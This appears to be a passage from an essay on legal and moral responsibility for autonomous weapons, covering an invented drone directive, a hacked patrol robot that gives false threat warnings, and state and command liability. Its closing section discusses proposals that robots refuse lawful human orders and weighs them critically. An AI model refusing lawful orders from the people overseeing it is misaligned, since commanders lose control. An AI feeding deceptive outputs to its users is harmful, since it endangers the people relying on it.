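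For an armed reconnaissance drone, an invented directive might read as follows.

1. If the link fails for less than two minutes, continue along the route and attack nothing.
2. If it fails for longer, and satellite and inertial navigation agree to within two kilometres, fly to the holding point behind friendly lines and attack nothing.
3. If they disagree, erase the keys, ignore the satellite signal and fly towards friendly territory on inertial navigation.
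4. An attack on the missile launcher that the operator marked before the link failed may continue for up to three minutes, if the launcher has stayed in view and no other vehicle is within 100 metres of it.
5. All permission to attack ends at 18:00.
6. In any other situation, attack nothing and follow instruction 3.

The fourth instruction follows the Pentagon's 2012 clause, because it lets the drone finish attacking a target that a person selected but not look for a new one. The fifth is a version of the 1907 rule. The whole directive also records what the commander knew and permitted, which would help investigators.

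One objection to rules set in advance is that nobody foresees every case. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the drone is damaged or whether a vehicle is nearby, can combine in 1,024 ways. An officer who spent one minute on each would need about 17 hours. The list would still omit events the officer hadn't thought of, such as a ceasefire beginning at 17:30 or the launcher's crew climbing out with their hands up.

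In English law, an advance refusal of medical treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient didn't anticipate the current circumstances and would have decided differently if they had. A doctor can make that judgement, but a drone can check only the conditions programmed into it, so it may follow an instruction that any person would see no longer made sense.

This makes the default, the last instruction in the list, very important. Suppose one flight in 100 loses its link for long enough to matter, and one loss in 20 leads to a situation that the directive doesn't cover. Over 10,000 flights, the default would decide what happens about five times. "Attack nothing" is usually the right default for a weapon sent out to attack, because the result is one missed target. It may be the wrong default for a weapon that protects people. An air-defence battery that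 shut down whenever it lost contact with headquarters would leave everyone around it exposed, and an enemy could cause the shutdown by jamming the link.

A patient can also name someone else to decide for them, and commanders could do the same. The directive could authorise a second unit, closer to the drone and with its own transmitter, to give orders if the first link failed. The drone would then need to hold that unit's keys, which an enemy who captured it could also find.

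The comparison with medicine fails on consent. Patients accept risks to themselves, but most of the people a drone might kill by mistake have never agreed to the risk, and no wording in a directive can change that. A directive can show that the commander thought carefully about them beforehand, but it doesn't make an attack lawful if Article 57 would have required the commander to call it off before launch.

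## Who is responsible: the case of a hacked patrol robot

A robot can cause a death even when its commander has followed every rule and written a careful directive. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) describes a platoon patrolling in a foreign country with an armed robot teamed with one of the soldiers. Enemy hackers have got into the robot's software without the platoon's knowledge. The robot warns of threats that don't exist, and its human teammate opens fire and kills a member of his own platoon.

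The hardware for an armed patrol robot already exists. In 2021 Ghost Robotics and SWORD Defense Systems published a photo of a doglike robot with a rifle on its back, according to Fortune (2023). Six leading robot makers later spoke out against arming their products.

In the hypothetical case, a soldier pulls the trigger and the robot never fires, so the patrol complies with any rule that requires a human in the loop. Walker-Munro and Assaad conclude that having a human in the loop does not safeguard against failure. Information flows both ways between soldier and robot, so an enemy who controls the robot can also influence what the soldier believes.

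They do not specify what the commander knew beforehand, and responsibility depends heavily on that. The three versions below are invented. Each has five parties who might be responsible: the soldier who operates the robot, the commander, the maker, the state that owns the robot, and the hacker.

### If nobody could have known

Suppose the hackers used a flaw that nobody else had discovered. The robot passed its checks that morning, and the soldier had three seconds to react to its warning.

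For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). The soldier meant to shoot, but he believed his target was an attacker. An honest mistake of this kind generally rules out murder, and if it was also reasonable, it normally rules out negligence too. Walker-Munro and Assaad suggest asking whether a person knew the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and was free to choose it. The soldier didn't know the warning was false. He could have held his fire, but he had no reason to think that was safer, and almost no time to decide.

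The commander had no information to act on. The maker could argue that no reasonably practicable test would have found the flaw, which lawyers call the "state of the art" defence. That defence depends on how hard the maker looked, since a more thorough search might have found the flaw.

The hacker caused the death on purpose, but may not have committed a crime. Members of an enemy's armed forces may lawfully kill opposing soldiers and deceive them. They may not kill by perfidy, which means betraying a promise of legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender, but a false threat warning isn't such a promise. Using the warnings to make the soldier shoot civilians would be a war crime, because under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person can commit a crime through somebody else who is innocent. A civilian hacker has no soldier's immunity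 and could face an ordinary murder charge whether the victims were soldiers or civilians.

In this version of the case, a comrade has killed a soldier, and quite possibly nobody has committed a crime. The state would normally support the dead soldier's family as it does after other deaths in service.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Schieman summarises and rejects this argument in *The Soldier’s Share*.

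1. An army fights justly only if somebody can properly answer for any unjustified killing.
2. A sufficiently advanced weapon will choose targets on the basis of internal states that resemble beliefs and values, so nobody can fully predict its choices.
3. Its designers can't fairly take the blame for a choice they neither made nor could foresee.
4. The commander sent the weapon into battle but didn't control its choice, so blaming the commander is unfair too.
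5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Nobody can therefore answer for the killing, and it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument doesn't fit the patrol robot, because the robot made no choice of its own. The hackers decided what it would report, and the soldier fired. If nobody is guilty, that is mainly because the laws of war allow enemies to kill each other's soldiers, as they do with artillery. Sparrow's problem would arise if an unhacked robot had chosen on its own to fire and killed the wrong person.

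Schieman's main reply is that the commander can fairly take the blame. He argues that a weapon's autonomy is only a power that people delegate to it, so they remain responsible. His example is Captor, an American sea mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected what sounded like a Soviet submarine. Captor could only identify a particular noise and attack its source. The commanders who used it were responsible for choosing places and times where this was acceptable.

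Someone who agrees with Sparrow could answer that this blames commanders for gambling, not for the killing itself. If two commanders take the same gamble and only one of the weapons kills a family, both have behaved equally well or badly. Schieman accepts some unfairness ("so much the worse for fairness") because commanders are uniquely able to set the conditions for lawful killing. His reply works well for a weapon with a known error rate but less well for a hacked one, because a commander can infer little from a good record about an enemy who broke in last night.

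A second reply is that people can share responsibility. Schieman points out that soldiers always fight for a political community's ends and share responsibility with those who direct them. Walker-Munro and Assaad propose a legal version, borrowed from Australian road-freight law, which requires everyone who handles a shipment to keep it safe as far as reasonably practicable. After a death, investigators would examine design, testing, contracts, training and deployment, and one person's liability wouldn't reduce anyone else's. Investigators wouldn't have to work out whether the human or the machine had made the decision.

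This would probably reveal many failures that a trial of one soldier would miss. But if everyone did their job properly, there is no blame to share. Walker-Munro and Assaad also say that a person who acts on misleading data is still liable for not checking it another way. That may be fair to a pilot who had time to look at the target, but their own test of what is reasonably practicable ought to excuse a soldier who had three seconds.

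A senior person could also agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015. Someone who signs an advance control directive similarly accepts responsibility for the actions it authorises. The signer would have a strong reason to check the robot's security first, and the victim's family would know whom to confront.

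The objection is that a signature makes someone answerable without making them guilty. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but hasn't broken a promise. Imprisoning an officer for a hack that nobody could have detected would make a scapegoat of someone who volunteered to be answerable. It would be more reasonable for the officer to accept duties such as explaining the death publicly, arranging compensation and perhaps resigning.

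### If the commander had a warning and kept the robot

In the second version, an intelligence officer told the commander before the patrol that two robots of the same model had reported gunmen in empty buildings. The commander took the robot anyway, because it had found four roadside bombs that month, and didn't pass on the warning.

Command responsibility seems the obvious charge, since it makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, traces the doctrine to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. Schieman draws the "should have known" standard from the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. But Article 86 requires that superiors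 knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. Under that wording, it matters a great deal whether the intelligence officer's message reached the commander.

The doctrine still doesn't fit the patrol, because the soldier made an honest mistake and no subordinate committed a crime. If the robot had fired by itself, a prosecutor would have to argue that the robot was the subordinate. A robot takes orders, and its commander can usually switch it off. But it can't form criminal intent, so it can't commit the crime on which the commander's liability depends, and nobody can punish it. It is more natural to treat the robot as a weapon and judge the commander's own decision to use it.

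Schieman's moral argument doesn't depend on the robot being legally a subordinate. He compares a limited machine with Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with other soldiers, raped a 14-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet he stayed on duty. Schieman thinks his superiors would have been negligent even if he had never killed the family. Likewise, keeping a suspect robot in service can be wrong even if nothing happens. But the warning signs in Green's case were much stronger than two odd reports.

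The commander is more likely to face a charge of negligence under military law. In the American system, dereliction of duty can be the neglect of a duty the commander knew or should have known about. Negligent homicide requires only a lack of reasonable care that causes a death, while involuntary manslaughter by negligence requires a more serious disregard of foreseeable consequences.

In a real case from 2002, an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan mistook a Canadian training exercise for an attack on him and bombed it, killing four soldiers, although a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter but later dropped the charge. A general found him guilty of dereliction of duty without a court martial, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. Like the soldier on patrol, the pilot reacted to a threat that didn't exist, but the controller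 had given him a reason to wait.

The exclusion threshold gives a rough test of whether the patrol commander took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test in 1947, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. If a compromised robot would do ten times as much damage as leaving a sound one behind, the threshold is 9.1%. Suppose the two odd reports put the chance of compromise at 5%. Taking the robot was then defensible. However, telling the soldier to look for himself before trusting a warning would have taken almost no effort and was worth doing even at 5%, so the commander was probably negligent in not telling him.

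A court would also need to know what a careful officer does in such a case. An article in The Cove notes that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet define the standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation. It suggests a spoken routine in which the operator states the recommendation, the system's confidence, the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each. That might work in the 90 seconds the article describes, but a patrol under apparent attack would have to settle most of these points before leaving base.

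The soldier's responsibility depends on whether he knew of the doubts, and the maker's on whether it had heard about the false reports. Walker-Munro and Assaad want makers to disclose all possible safety issues. They say a maker can still be liable after delivering the robot to the armed forces.

### State responsibility when the enemy controls the weapon

States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which largely reflect customary law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Suppose the soldier had killed a local civilian. A soldier is an organ of the state, so his shot would be attributable to it even though hackers deceived him. Whether the shot breached an obligation would depend largely on the precautions he and his commander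 had taken.

Suppose the hackers take over the robot completely and fire its rifle themselves. If they belong to the enemy's armed forces, the shot is attributable to the enemy state. If they are a private group, a state is generally responsible only if it directed or controlled them. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation, which is often very hard to prove for a cyber attack.

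The state that owns the robot may still be responsible for its own failures, such as leaving a suspect robot armed. It could plead force majeure, which covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes it materially impossible to meet its obligations. The plea is unavailable if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, but merely contributing to the situation doesn't rule it out. The plea might succeed if nobody could have known about the flaw, but it would be weaker if a commander had ignored a warning. The state would also have to show that the hack happened, which could mean revealing how the robot works. Erasing the robot to protect its secrets may also destroy the proof.

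A state can compensate victims before these questions are settled. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988.

### If the commander left the robot behind

In the third version, the commander hears the same warning and leaves the robot at base. The patrol passes a roadside bomb that the robot would probably have found, and two soldiers die. Technicians later establish that nobody had hacked this robot.

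By the arithmetic above, taking the robot was the better choice, but that doesn't make leaving it negligent. Nobody could have known whether the chance of compromise was 5% or 15%, and careful officers could disagree. Courts are supposed to judge commanders on what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him, and the tribunal judged the situation as it had appeared to him.

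Suppose 100 commanders each have a patrol robot that is equally likely to have been hacked. If they all take the robots on patrol, the robots cause five deaths. If they all leave them behind, roadside bombs cause three. Leaving the robots behind is the better policy, but three commanders will have to explain a death, and nobody can identify the five people the policy saved. Commanders will leave robots behind too often if the army investigates only deaths that robots cause, and use them too often if it investigates only deaths that robots might have prevented.

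The state may bear more responsibility than the commander. In 2013 the British Supreme Court allowed families to pursue negligence claims against the Ministry of Defence over soldiers' deaths in Iraq. One soldier had died when another British tank fired on his, and the claimants said the ministry should have provided better recognition equipment and training. The court distinguished decisions in battle from earlier decisions about equipment. By that reasoning, the commander's choice on the day might be immune from a claim, while the ministry might have to explain why the platoon had no second bomb detector and no way to test the robot.

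If the enemy planted the false reports to make the platoon leave its robot behind, that was probably a lawful trick against soldiers. If the robot had instead been guarding a market and a bomber then killed civilians there, the bomber would be guilty of a war crime, but that wouldn't make the commander guilty of one.

Investigators would have to look for different evidence in each version.

| Party | Nobody could have known | Commander kept the robot | Commander left it behind |
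|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | What could he see without the robot? | Did anyone tell him about the doubts? | Did he search the route properly? |
| Commander | Was there really no warning? | When did the warning arrive, and how specific was it? | What other ways of finding bombs were available? |
| Maker | Would normal security tests have found the flaw? | Did it know of the false reports? | Could it have cleared the robot in time? |
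| State | Who approved the robot's security? | Did units share reports of odd behaviour? | Why was there no replacement? |
| Hacker | Soldier or civilian, and whose? | The same, and did the hacker cause the earlier reports too? | Did anyone plant the reports to get the robot excluded? |

### A command system that undermines the commander

In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew argues that the design of a command system can prevent a commander from making real decisions. He starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese symbols and uses a rulebook to choose which symbols to send back. The man's answers are correct, but he doesn't understand them.

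Hew compares him with a commander who sees only symbols on a screen and reacts to them by rote. To be a moral agent, someone who can deserve praise or blame, a commander must work with what the symbols mean and be able to check that they are true, including that the sensors are working and that people are using them correctly. A commander who can check but neglects to do so remains responsible. If the designers never provided a way to check, some responsibility may pass to them, but Hew knows of no established method for dividing it.

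He tests this on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's identification system probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft near the airport, but the display put that reply next to the airliner's symbol. Later the captain asked, "What is 4474 doing?" He most likely meant the approaching airliner, which had carried that track number earlier. By then the number belonged to a different aircraft, which was descending and accelerating. At least one crew member apparently typed in 4474 and got that aircraft's data.

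The hack makes it harder for the commander and the soldier to check what is true. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003. It would help if the robot sent its camera picture with every warning, because a person can judge a picture better than a red symbol, but a hacker who controls the robot may be able to fake the picture too.

Hew's conditions may be too strict. A soldier who hears a comrade shout that there is a gunman on the left can't verify that in three seconds either, yet few people would say he has stopped being a moral agent. He seems to be an agent with a good excuse. Hew's argument is stronger against systems that leave a commander unable to check anything for hours or days, because someone chose to build them that way.

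### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to calculate how much a person contributes to what a human and a machine do together. They call this causal responsibility, as distinct from legal or moral responsibility. For a weapon that classifies targets and a human who decides whether to fire, the formula is

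Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Y is the machine's report and Z is the action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is one bit for a yes-or-no question with equal odds and zero for a certainty. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action once the machine's report is known. The result runs from 0, when the report completely determines the action, to 1, when the action is independent of the report.

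Suppose the robot reports a threat in 50 of 100 encounters. A soldier who fires on every report, and never otherwise, has a share of 0, even though he pulls the trigger. Another soldier fires at 45 of the 50 reported threats and in five of the other 50 encounters. He fires half the time, so H(Z) is one bit. H(Z|Y) is 0.47 bits, which makes his share 47%. If he goes against the robot's advice only once in each group of 50, his share drops to 14%.

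The measure captures independence rather than care. A soldier who ignored the robot and tossed a coin before each shot would score 100%.

Douer and Meyer also calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do. In their main example, the human's share of responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. When both were equally good and fairly accurate, the share was 40–60%. It also rose when the human and the machine's designers disagreed about how bad different mistakes were, because the human then had reason to rely less on the machine.

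In this simple model, it makes no difference whether the human has to approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it. But the calculation leaves out time, and on a real patrol the difference between approving an attack and stopping one can be decisive. Douer and Meyer warn that blaming operators who contributed very little exposes them to unjustified legal liability.

The model assumes that the machine's reliability is constant and that the human knows it. A hack breaks both assumptions. The soldier still trusts the robot as he did the day before, so his calculated share of responsibility may be close to zero when his own judgement would be most useful. A low score would support his excuse, but it doesn't show how to divide the remaining responsibility among the hacker, the maker and the commander.

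Real soldiers may also rely on machines less than a rational operator would. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that recorded participants' decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The results suggest that people don't always give weight to an AI tool's data. If most soldiers in such a simulation ignored the robot's false warning, the soldier who fired would find it harder to claim that he had no real choice.

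### Whom people blame

*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three survey studies on how people judge humans and machines in a military dilemma. Participants read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot. The agent could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack.

Seventy-two percent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% about the drone. Those willing to judge the machines applied the same norms to them as to the human pilot. But they distributed blame differently, depending on whether the agent launched or cancelled the strike.

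The researchers suggest that people more readily see a human pilot than a machine as part of a social structure that can justify a decision. For example, a pilot who launches a strike can point to the superiors who approved it, while one who cancels may seem to defy them. That approval may do less to excuse a drone that launches a strike, and people may blame a drone less for cancelling one.

*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reviewed research of this kind and likewise found that many people judge machines morally and hold them to human norms. In the 2019 study, however, almost half of the respondents weren't comfortable judging the drone at all, so the blame ratings for it come only from the others.

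The strike dilemma also differs from the patrol case, in which neither the robot nor the soldier knowingly chose to endanger a comrade. People might treat a hacked robot as a victim, a tool or a traitor, and the dilemma can't show which. Members of a court martial bring such intuitions to the trial. If they don't see the robot as part of the chain of command, they may put more of the blame on the soldier beside it.

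### Should a robot be able to refuse an order?

Some researchers want machines to catch human mistakes, in addition to having humans catch machine mistakes. French and Lindsay report the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that fear and rage lead soldiers to break the laws of war, and that robots could do better. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard propose that future robots reject some orders. Several independent systems would each check one thing, such as whether the target is correct or whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. The robot would refuse unlawful orders, and also lawful ones that resulted from human error or motives such as revenge.

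That would give robots more freedom to refuse than some soldiers have. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, whereas German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. They acknowledge the objection that a machine may lack the agency and subtle reasoning needed to decide whether to disobey. Their answer depends on future machines having much better judgement than today's.

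They compare refusal with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. They also mention the malfunction that grounded the Boeing 737 Max in 2019, but that malfunction seriously weakens the comparison. The 737 Max's system relied on a single sensor each time it activated. In two crashes, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died. A hacked robot could override its commander in the same way. Checks help only if they use independent data and the enemy can't reach all of them at once.

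When a robot refuses an order, its commander has to work out why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one order in 1,000 should be refused. A sound robot refuses nine in ten of those but also wrongly refuses one proper order in 500. One robot in 200 is compromised and refuses half its orders. If a robot refuses an order, there is about a 17% chance that it is sound and has correctly refused a bad order, a 37% chance that it is sound but mistaken, and a 46% chance that it is compromised. A refusal could therefore be a reason both to recheck the order and to distrust the robot.

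The commander could first give the robot a few harmless orders. If it refuses those too, it is probably broken or compromised, but a clever hacker would make it obey them. A more useful test is to make the robot give a reason that people can check without relying on it. If it refuses to fire because there are children behind a wall, somebody can look behind the wall or send another drone. A sealed module with its own keys could sign the refusal so that hackers who controlled only the main computer couldn't forge it, though they could still feed the module false sensor data.

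Designers could also let a robot hold its fire against orders, but never fire, move or pass on targets against them. People can also die because the robot holds its fire, especially if it is protecting them, so the commander would still need another weapon available. The robot should not be allowed to refuse an order to stop, disarm or switch off. If it ignores such an order after the order has been properly authenticated, the commander should treat it as dangerous, whatever reason it gives.
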